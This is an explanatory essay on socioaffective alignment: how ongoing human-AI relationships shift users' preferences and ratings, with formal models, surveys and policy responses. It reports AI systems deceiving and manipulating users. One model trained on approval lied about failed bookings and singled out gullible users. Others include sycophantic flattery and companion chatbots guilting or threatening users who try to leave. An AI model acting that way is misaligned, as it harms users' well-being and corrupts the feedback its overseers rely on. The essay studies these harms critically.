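# Socioaffective alignment: aligning AI within ongoing human-AI relationships

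## What is socioaffective alignment, and why was it proposed?

Socioaffective alignment means making an AI system serve a person's goals while accounting for how the person and the system change each other, socially and emotionally, as they interact over time. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They argue that judging whether an AI assistant or companion behaves as it should requires looking at its effects on the user as well as its answers. Someone who talks to the same system for months may come to want different things and to judge the system differently, partly because of those conversations.

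Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote the paper with Chris Summerfield of Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, and Bertie Vidgen of the company Contextual AI. Kirk and Summerfield also belonged to the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Kirk posted the preprint on 4 February 2025, and the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* published the paper that May. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments. Its evidence comes from other people's work in psychology and computer science and from reports about companion apps.

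### Reward function and reward signal

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably act on the goals or values it ought to serve. In the conventional picture that Kirk and colleagues start from, the work has two parts. Developers specify or demonstrate human goals for the AI to learn, and the authors call this the reward function. For an assistant with one user, it amounts to that user's goals and preferences. Then somebody checks whether the AI meets those goals and gives feedback, which the authors call the reward signal. A thumbs-up on an answer is a reward signal. (Machine-learning engineers usually mean something narrower by these terms: a formula, and the number that the formula yields.)

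Suppose a user practises writing job applications with an AI to get better at it. The goal of writing better is the reward function, and the user's rating after each session is the reward signal. After a year, the user may no longer care about writing well because the AI writes the applications. The user may also have grown fond of the assistant and rate weak advice generously. High ratings would then be poor evidence that the assistant is doing its job.

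To keep the mathematics tractable, alignment researchers have mostly treated the user's goals as stable, settled in advance and independent of anything the AI does. Kirk and colleagues argue that human preferences have none of these properties, and that a relationship with an AI disturbs both the reward function and the reward signal. The AI then pursues what they call a non-stationary target, which moves partly because the AI is pursuing it. They credit earlier work on this effect, including a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues on reward functions that an AI can influence, but add that it should grow a good deal stronger once people see the AI as a social partner and keep up a relationship with it. They fear this will lead to "social reward hacking", in which an AI's use of social cues earns it good scores now but harms the user's long-term well-being.

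### Zooming out and zooming in

By 2025 many researchers had argued that alignment is more than an engineering problem. Those who take a sociotechnical approach study how institutions, markets and cultures shape AI, and how AI shapes them. Kirk and colleagues call this zooming out. This wider view reveals conflicts between people over whose preferences count, how to represent historically excluded groups, and who decides when interests clash.

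A socioaffective approach focuses on one user and one AI, and on conflicts within that user, such as between what they want tonight and what they would be glad of in five years. If someone consults a chatbot every evening about a troubled marriage, a sociotechnical researcher would ask whose idea of a good marriage went into the training data, and how the company earns money from long conversations. A socioaffective researcher would ask whether the user's own idea of a good marriage has shifted since the talks began, and whether the user would endorse the shift on reflection. The two approaches overlap a little, since a company's interest in long conversations comes from the market but affects the relationship between the user and the AI.

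The authors present the two approaches as complements, following a pattern from safety engineering. Specialists in aviation and workplace safety study both the individual operator's mental load and errors of judgement and the organisation around that operator. The comparison is fair but limited, because the difficulty here is that people's goals can change as they use AI, whereas a pilot still wants to land the plane after a year with the autopilot. The case for giving the psychology of human-AI relationships as much attention as the societal and technical work also depends on the authors' expectation that dealing with AI will increasingly shape people's goals.

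### How contact comes to feel like a relationship

The authors give a partly biological explanation for why people bond with software. The brain's reward system responds to social rewards, such as being liked or understood by another person, much as it responds to material ones, and it does so for almost any cooperative partner. But heavy use and detailed data about the user cannot be enough to create a bond. Britons average almost five hours a day on their mobile phones, and recommendation feeds draw on very detailed records of their users' tastes, yet hardly anyone feels close to either.

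The paper explains the difference with a theory from the 1990s, "computers are social actors", associated with Clifford Nass. The theory holds that people treat a technology socially when it meets two conditions. It must give social cues, such as a greeting, a joke or, for a robot, a facial expression. It must also have perceived agency, meaning that the user takes it to be the source of the messages rather than a channel for another human's. A phone lacks perceived agency because it carries other people's words. A language model easily meets both conditions because it converses fluently and developers can prompt or fine-tune it to maintain one persona, which gives the user a consistent character to address.

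A simple program can meet both conditions. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. It replied in words, and the replies seemed to come from ELIZA itself. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Kirk and colleagues cite the story to show that basic rules can evoke human attachment. It is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a person can know something is a program and still want privacy to talk to it. Attachment presumably takes longer than a few exchanges. Kirk and colleagues also complain that much of the science on how people respond to computers, from Nass's experiments to recent work on language models, rests on single sessions.

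To get from one conversation to a relationship, they borrow three features from the social psychology of human relationships:

- **Interdependence:** what each party does affects how things turn out for the other.
- **Irreplaceability:** the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one party's place.
- **Continuity:** the contacts form a series, in which earlier ones influence later ones.

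Personalisation, the adaptation of an AI to a single user, should strengthen all of these. A system that stores past conversations and uses what it learned from them provides continuity. As user and system adjust to each other, their exchanges come to feel interdependent. The system also becomes harder to replace, because it accumulates information about the user that a generic model lacks. Trials have since tested this prediction about personalisation.

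The authors say less about agentic abilities, the capacity to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They expect these abilities to create dependencies that chat alone would not, and so to deepen reliance on one particular assistant. For example, if an assistant books a user's travel and answers their mail, the user's day depends on it, each task builds on the last, and switching to a rival is a nuisance. This kind of dependence doesn't require closeness, since people also find it a nuisance to change banks without feeling close to their bank. The authors do not distinguish it from the kind that makes a friend irreplaceable.

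Users can now move an assistant's stored memories to a competing assistant, which complicates the idea that those memories make it irreplaceable. In March 2026, Google launched a tool for moving memories from other assistants into its own, Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes the launch demonstration, in which one person's stored memories arrive as a block of pasted text titled "User Onboarding Memory Log". A particular model's manner is probably harder to transfer.

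### Why the user's perception is what counts

Interdependence sounds odd when one party is a chatbot, since it is unclear how anything could turn out well or badly for it. Kirk and colleagues therefore consider only what the user perceives. They write that whether the AI "feels" that it is in a relationship is "largely irrelevant", and they do not think that consciousness or emotion drives the behaviour of current systems in the way it drives human relationships. They draw on research into parasocial relationships, which are one-sided bonds such as a viewer's affection for a television presenter. Psychologists have found that these bonds still influence the person's behaviour and well-being.

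This approach is sensible because the argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious, and researchers can test it by asking users what they perceive. The parasocial comparison is loose, however, because a chatbot, unlike a television presenter, answers each message and adjusts to what the user says. Findings about television may well understate the effect.

People also perceive chatbots as human-like to different degrees. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked people who use chatbots at least weekly how human-like the exchanges feel. About 45% answered "slightly", 36% "moderately", 5% "completely" and 12% "not at all". Someone who answered "not at all" might still confide in a chatbot every night and change their mind because of it. The socioaffective alignment paper is less informative about such users, although the concern about shifting preferences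 also applies to them.

### What has dated since 2025

Kirk and colleagues wrote that AI interactions "still typically consist of sessions that start anew", with limited memory and little adaptation to the user. This stopped being true of ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, before the journal version of their paper came out. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced in an update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that ChatGPT now draws on all of a user's past conversations, as well as the facts users had asked it to save. Paying customers got this first, and free users began to receive it on 3 June (Willison, 2025). A year later, OpenAI introduced a memory system that also revises what it has stored as time passes, according to *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026).

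The authors also wrote that most people's interactions with AI were not yet agentic. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring valuable assets. These changes help the paper's case, particularly continuity, which was a forecast in February 2025 and is now an ordinary product feature.

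Their other remark about the present, that most people do not have close relationships with AI, has held up better. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, the figures are 20% and 7%.

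*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran in May 2026, gives a much higher figure of 27% of American adults online. Much of the gap is due to its definition. Rainie and Husser, who directed the survey, counted as an "AI companion user" anyone who had recently used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of the 1,000 users they questioned had used AI to entertain themselves. Only 20% had used it when lonely, or about 5% of online adults, which is close to Pew's 4% for companionship. Still, 31% of these users consider their AI a friend, or about one online adult in twelve, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it.

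Surveys in Britain have found higher figures. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a later study by four of the same authors, includes a survey of 2,028 UK adults. Over the previous year, a third of them had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The weekly and daily figures matter most for an argument about lasting relationships. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 and found that 20% had tried an AI companion on a platform such as Replika, though nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. Their sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey that they cite.

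In the surveys, most people who use AI for company or support use general-purpose systems, whereas many of the 2025 paper's examples come from companion apps such as Replika and Character AI. Among those in the survey of 2,028 UK adults who had used AI for company or support, 68% had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used one designed for companionship. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) surveyed 467 British and American adults who use AI socially. Three quarters named a general-purpose model as their companion, and on average they had kept the companion for about 19 months, though this varied very widely.

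*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) offers an explanation, which is that people come with a task and receive emotional support along the way from a system that is always available and answers at once. The paper by Kirk and colleagues opens with a similar case, a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without expecting or wanting to. If that is the common route, the argument applies to ordinary assistants as much as to companion apps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* also documents a clear rise in relationship-seeking behaviour among 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025, meaning displays of personality, simulated emotion and personal investment that invite a bond.

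## How can a relationship change what an AI is aligned to?

A bond with an AI can change both what a person wants (the reward function) and how that person judges the AI (the reward signal). If a developer trains an assistant on its users' ratings, both changes affect the next round of ratings and therefore the training, but the developer sees only that the ratings went up.

Kirk and colleagues expect a social AI to have more of this influence, partly because users may feel indebted to it or want to please it. They cite research on human relationships, in which people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports that the appeal of relationship-seeking AI fades over a month while attachment persists, so early ratings are a poor guide.

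### A model in which preferences move

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It starts from the Markov decision process, the usual model of an AI making a series of choices. The model has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that yields the most reward over some period.

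Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. Each one, written θ, covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A family of reward functions, one for each θ, so that the same event can score differently depending on who the person has become.
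- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action.

In an ongoing relationship, an AI's actions help determine what the person will later want. Often no single policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could develop, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous. In their example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100, but rates each later exposure at 100 because by then he likes it. Over three or more steps, an AI that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each moment will convert him and keep him converted.

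### An invented example

In this made-up example, a user practises job applications with an AI coach for three weeks, and the coach is either candid throughout or flattering throughout. At first the user values a candid week at 6 and a flattering week at 4. After a single flattering week, the user values a candid week at 2 and a flattering week at 9, having come to enjoy praise and to find criticism hard to take.

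If we score each week by the user's preferences that week, the flattering coach gets 4 + 9 + 9 = 22 and the candid coach gets 18. But the same user would sincerely prefer the candid coach by 18 to 12 when signing up, and the flattering coach by 27 to 6 after the flattering weeks.

Now suppose the user's preferences don't change. Each candid week is still worth 6 to the user and each flattering week 4, but after the first week the user is fond of the flattering coach and rates it 8. Over three weeks, flattery earns 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 in ratings and candour earns 18, though flattery is worth only 12 to the user.

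In the first case the ratings are accurate, so better measurement would not help, and somebody has to decide which version of the user the AI should be aligned to. The second case is a measurement error, which a developer could in principle find by checking whether the applications got any better. Real relationships probably involve some of each, and a developer can't tell how much from a thumbs-up.

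### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different answer to that question. The table applies them to the first case above, assuming that the user's preferences would not have changed without a coach and that a week with no coach is worth 0.

| Notion | Preferences that do the scoring | Result for the coach | Main weakness |
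|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those of each moment | Flattery, 22 to 18 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Flattery, 27 to 18 | Ignores every objection from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Candour, 18 to 12 | Locks in the starting preferences, good or bad |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Candour, 18 to 12 | Gives no credit for changes the AI helps bring about |
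| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the AI may not alter their course | Candour, since flattery breaks the rule | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those of the present step only | Candour, 6 to 4 | Still favours tricks that pay at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
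| ParetoUD | All of them, each compared with having no AI | No verdict | Often permits only inaction |

Four of the notions favour candour here, but that depends on the user's starting values. If the user had arrived with values of 2 for candour and 9 for flattery, all four would favour flattery, even if a week or two of candour would have changed the user's mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies this kind of lock-in across a whole population. In its equations, each person's assistant keeps a running model of the user's values and pulls the user towards that model. When society changes, a pull of fixed strength can stop people from adapting. People may also keep using an assistant because it agrees with them, even after their shared values no longer match everyone else's. These results come from simulated people, and whether they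 hold for real users depends on how strongly real assistants pull.

An AI judged by a person's initial preferences can still change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, and he will then find that he dislikes being a poet.

ParetoUD is designed to avoid choosing between selves. It admits only policies that every reachable self rates at least as highly as having no AI. From these it picks a policy to which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. The coach example raises a different problem, because both selves prefer either coach to none, but each prefers a different coach.

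Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably fix the problem either. The flattering coach trails by 4 to 6 after one week but leads by 13 to 12 after two. For a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences, Carroll and colleagues prove that if the changed preferences allow a higher average reward in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change. Yet an AI that plans only one step ahead has an incentive to serve clickbait, which later loses it the user's trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

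These toy cases prove that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. They assume that the AI already knows everyone's preferences and how those would change, so real conditions are harder. More troubling, I think most readers would accept the AI's influence if the same numbers described a different story. If the choice were between familiar pop songs and jazz, an AI that spent a week winning someone over to jazz would have done them a favour. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, noting that the mathematics alone may not be enough to tell which influence is acceptable.

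### Social reward hacking

In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to create more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues combine this idea with social engineering, in which fraudsters win people's trust to exploit it. They define social reward hacking as an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions in a way that earns the AI short-term rewards but harms the user's long-term psychological well-being. Those rewards might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or higher ratings.

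Unlike romance fraud, social reward hacking doesn't require intent. Romance fraudsters, whose victims reported losses of £94.7 million in a year according to the City of London Police, deceive people deliberately for money. A company could also use social reward hacking on purpose, but training that rewards approval can produce flattery that nobody asked for. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when it is unintended, because there is no culprit to guard against.

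The definition excludes a clickbait feed, which hacks a reward but uses no social cues. It also excludes a language tutor whose jokes keep a learner practising, because the learner is better off, even though the tutor uses social cues and lengthens the conversation. Behaviour that neither training nor product design rewarded may be manipulative, but it isn't reward hacking, which matters for some of the evidence below.

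The short-term part of the definition is fairly easy to establish. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that current methods still rely heavily on conversational ratings, pairwise comparisons and other measures of immediate satisfaction. The long-term part requires a standard of well-being, and which standard to use is a separate dispute. *Position* (2026) suggests outcomes such as less regret, steady progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. Without such a standard, nobody could tell whether the user who now prefers flattery by 27 to 6 has been harmed or has simply developed a new preference.

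### Sycophancy

Kirk and colleagues give sycophancy as their first example. Users reward it even when they get nothing else from it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that most people preferred the sycophantic AI when offered a choice of response styles. They chose it because it made them feel most understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

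Training a model on users' approval can lead it to encourage harmful behavior and deceive users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that repeatedly retrained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a flight booking failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

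In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning they gave good feedback for harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. Adding safety training did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another AI to filter the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

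The prompts described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which helps explain how it could target them. Another language model supplied their feedback, and the therapy conversations lasted a single exchange. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, but it provides no evidence about attachment because none of these users had time to form any.

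A few months later, a milder case affected real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began a full rollback the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

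OpenAI's checks before launch failed to stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier company statement that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

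This is the clearest public case of a reward signal from users making a deployed model's behavior worse. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. The episode shows that users approved of answers that were bad for them, but it lasted only a few days, which is too short to show that a relationship had changed what they wanted.

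### When users try to leave

In the second form of social reward hacking, an AI uses emotion to keep a relationship from ending. Kirk and colleagues connect this with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify an AI or shut it down without it resisting. They cite Replika chatbots that urged users not to delete the app.

The connection is loose, since a user who deletes an app does not shut down the model behind it. The parallel is closer when a company wants to change or retire a model and its users object, as happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who saw their companion as inseparable from ChatGPT. Moving it to another service made no sense to them, so protest was their only option, and they collectively pressed the company to reverse its decision. This resistance comes from users and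 does not require the model to do anything.

The best numbers on goodbyes come from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They tested six popular companion apps, sending 200 farewells to each after a short chat, and two raters judged the replies. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
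|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

In typical replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed to need them. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so companion apps evidently don't have to behave this way. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the users.

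De Freitas and colleagues then tried such replies on 1,161 people who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye from the companion, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion instead said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained the effect of this teaser, and enjoyment did not. The pushier replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

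In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked just as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. So the trick requires social cues but no bond, although 15 minutes is too short to form much of a relationship, and guilt might work better after months of attachment. In a last study, clingy and coercive replies made people more inclined to quit the app. The teaser, which works best, did not, so companies have little commercial reason to drop it. The researchers did not measure long-term well-being, and an extra minute and a half of chat is at most a small harm.

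Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom also shared extracts from their chats. Only a few spoke of trying to leave. One woman had decided to delete her companion app after an exam, but had second thoughts during the farewell conversation. Another participant went back to the app Kindroid because its characters moved their faces and waved. A third told a possessive companion on Character.AI that she wanted to break up, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left.

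Chen and Hiniker attribute this pattern to design for profit, and some of their evidence fits. One participant said that making up after quarrels with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. But the character that threatened suicide was created by another user and based on a mentally ill character from a book, so it may have been playing its part. One companion told its user that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would always have it. The researchers did not examine how any of the systems were trained, and 16 volunteers cannot show how common such scenes are.

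### Setting limits on how preferences change

If an AI will influence its users whatever it does, the practical question is how much influence to allow, and of what kind. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take this view. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. In their scheme the AI maximises an estimate of the user's well-being, subject to five constraints:

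- **Inner coherence:** the AI should not deepen conflicts between the user's passing wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the user should not wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** the user's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI should not worsen factual errors that shape what the user wants.
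- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the AI is of what the user wants, the more it should keep the user's options open.

This adds useful structure to Carroll and colleagues' model. It treats preferences as layered, so a craving and a value can conflict in one person at the same moment. It also separates what the AI does from how designers present it, so a company worried about attachment could ask whether the AI's behavior or the notifications were causing the attachment.

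The flattering coach is a hard test for the scheme. It would pass reflective endorsement, because the user who looks back has already changed and now prefers flattery by 27 to 6. Bounded influence might rule it out. The user's value for candour fell by 4 and their value for flattery rose by 5, a shift of 9 if the changes are added, or about 6.4 as a straight-line distance. Kanwal and Tran mention both kinds of measure without choosing one, and they do not say how large a shift is too large. They also leave the baseline open, which might be no AI at all or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. They concede that comparing with no intervention would protect harmful habits such as an addiction.

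Epistemic integrity seems the easiest constraint to apply. If praise has led the user to overrate their job applications, employers' replies would soon reveal the factual error. There is much less to check when a companion tells a lonely person every night how much it enjoys their company. In that case, the scheme depends on the distance measure, the limit and the baseline, all of which Kanwal and Tran describe as open research questions.

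## What should an AI in a lasting relationship aim for, and who should decide?

Limiting how far an AI may shift someone's preferences doesn't settle what the AI should be helping that person towards. For that, Kirk and colleagues turn to basic psychological needs theory, a part of the self-determination theory that the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. It holds that people need three things for their well-being:

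- **Competence:** the experience of mastering a task or an area of life, including the ability to change one's own habits and surroundings.
- **Autonomy:** making choices that are authentically one's own, and not the product of someone else's agency.
- **Relatedness:** a sense of belonging and social connection.

These needs help specify what "long-term psychological well-being" means in the definition of social reward hacking. A job applicant whose writing gets worse is losing competence, even if they rate their AI coach higher. But the theory gives no way to weigh the needs against each other, and a companion can easily serve one while undermining another. Kirk and colleagues pair each need with a dilemma and suggest some directions, but they give no rule for settling any of the three dilemmas.

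### Tonight's wish and next year's

The dilemma about competence is whether an AI should give people what they want now or challenge them for the sake of their future selves, and how much the future should count. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, describe a student who started a relationship with an AI girlfriend while revising for a mathematics exam. Texting the AI became a nightly ritual that replaced calls with friends, and the student had to put her phone in a drawer to get any work done. The student told the researchers that she would like some help managing her use.

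Kirk and colleagues suggest friction by design, which means deliberately adding obstacles that steer people away from AI help before their own abilities weaken. A writing coach might ask for the user's draft before offering one, and a companion might stop chatting at an hour the user had picked. They also think an AI could help people change by offering relevant information and sound arguments, such as evidence-based health advice, if the user has sought that help.

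The student's case is fairly easy because she had both wishes at once. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, distinguish first-order from second-order agency. Giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit smoking serves only their first-order agency. An AI that supports the student's wish to revise is acting on something she already wants.

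It is harder to know what an AI should do for someone who doesn't want to get better at job applications and is happy to let the AI write them. Most people have stopped doing long division by hand and don't regret it. The theory doesn't list which skills a person must keep, so friction that one user welcomes will annoy another.

### Whose choice was it?

The dilemma about autonomy is how people can continue to make their own choices within a relationship that keeps changing what they prefer. Kirk and colleagues see danger in such relationships, but they also think an assistant that knows its user well could protect the user's attention and help them make decisions when there is too much information to sift through.

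One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 24-year-old man in a relationship with ChatGPT, used to take medication for anxiety. His companion helped him manage stress, partly by suggesting activities to improve his physical health, and he stopped taking the medication and left therapy. He says his anxiety is much better. Chen and Hiniker point out that patient and therapist should usually decide together when to end treatment.

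Whether this was his own choice depends on how he reached it, even though the outcome could be the same either way. Most people would call the influence legitimate if he tried the suggestions, noticed that he felt calmer and drew his own conclusion. They would be less sure if he stopped because a partner he adored kept telling him he was fine.

Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard in practice to tell legitimate change from undue influence by the AI or a third party. Their preference for rational persuasion rules out guilt and flattery. But closeness makes advice more persuasive, so an AI that gave only good reasons could still influence a user more than a stranger giving the same reasons would.

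### AI partners and human ones

The dilemma about relatedness is how to weigh the benefits of an AI companion against the human relationships it might displace. Kirk and colleagues accept that AI companions may ease loneliness, but they worry about both blatant interference, such as a chatbot telling someone to leave their wife, and more gradual effects. A companion that never argues may leave its user out of practice at compromise. Lonely people also tend to form stronger attachments to AI, which could start a cycle of relying more on it and less on other people.

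Chen and Hiniker did their interviews in spring and summer 2026, apparently with the same 16 young adults as in their study of break-ups. They heard about changes in both directions. The student with the phone in the drawer called her AI relationship "a trial run" and credited its pep talks with helping her make friends at college. Another woman learned to say when she was upset, so she didn't explode later.

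Others had lost interest in human partners. One woman said she now talked less to her boyfriend, who was "probably the biggest victim". Another felt she had already had an ideal relationship with her AI companion and so could accept a marriage without love. A man found himself wishing a future partner would be a little more obedient.

Sometimes the gain and the loss occurred in the same person, which a single score for "social skills" would miss. One woman had become more patient when other people lashed out, but found it harder to comfort them after being the one comforted for so long.

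The cycle of growing reliance is not inevitable either. One man lost interest in his companion once his exams were over, and a woman deleted her app when she had got over a break-up and was seeing more of her friends. But seven of the 16 volunteers had broken up with their companions, and five of those seven went back, some because they were lonely. These are all volunteers' accounts of their own lives, and Chen and Hiniker warn against reading them as cause and effect.

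Shi (2026), in *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI*, takes older people as the main case and proposes "bounded alignment", in which designers would build companions that are good enough to help but deliberately limited, to leave room for human relationships. Such a companion might admit its limits, let the user control the pace, and be unavailable at some hours.

Shi describes a problem with that last idea in the same paper. Companions are most valuable when human support is out of reach, such as late at night. Closing them then would send users to people who are unavailable. The limit makes more sense if the user sets it, or if someone first checks that the user has anyone else to turn to.

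### Tools that help people notice

Kirk and colleagues end by calling for three kinds of work:

- **Studies of real use:** research on actual conversations in natural settings, in place of simulated ones, with users' psychological and behavioural responses as a main object of study.
- **Formal models of influence:** theory that can state when an AI's actions have caused a change in a person.
- **Oversight tools:** systems that flag harmful patterns before they develop and help users recognise dynamics they would not endorse if they were aware of them.

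The oversight tools have two jobs, flagging changes in how people use the AI and helping users judge those changes for themselves. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants began with about two hours of chat a day and ended up chatting from morning until she fell asleep, skipping classes to do it. A tool doing the first job would have flagged this at some point. For the second job, it would have shown her how her days had changed, with a question about whether she was happy with that. It would help to record what she wanted at the start and compare it with her answer.

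Developers have made more progress on the first job. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025), Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, promised that the company would expand its tests of model behaviour that may affect users emotionally. She also said it would use the findings in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

That October OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to address emotional reliance. According to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, the company defines this as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI trained the model to notice when someone treats ChatGPT as a main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with real people and professional help. The company says it will expect the same of future models.

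OpenAI also reported, based on its own tests and clinicians' reviews, that the new model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. That reduction is hard to interpret without knowing how common the bad responses were. More importantly for a lasting relationship, OpenAI was grading replies, so a model could pass by recommending friends and therapists at the right moments even if its users kept seeing less of both.

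Advice of this kind can also hurt. Shi notes that users often feel rejected when an AI redirects them to other people, especially if they came to the AI because nobody else was available. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told DeepSeek's chatbot that she loved it, and it kept replying that she should love someone in the real world. She found this painful and kept pleading, and after three or four days it agreed to be her partner. In Kirk and colleagues' version, the user would see the pattern and judge it for herself. That might feel less like a refusal, but nobody has shown that it works better.

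OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out the five values around which the company reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to competence and autonomy combined.

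The new Spec also has a section on how the model should use conversations and memories as evidence of what a person intends and prefers. In a long relationship, the AI's own behavior produces some of that evidence. For example, if an AI coach has flattered someone for a year, its memory will contain plenty of evidence that the person likes flattery.

The rewritten Model Spec may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges it philosophically and practically similar to the old version, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases, which include the three dilemmas.

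### Who may override a stated wish?

Anyone who wants an AI to look after people's long-term good has to answer the charge of paternalism. If a user asks for one thing and the AI decides something else would be better for them, it is not obvious who gave it the right to make that decision.

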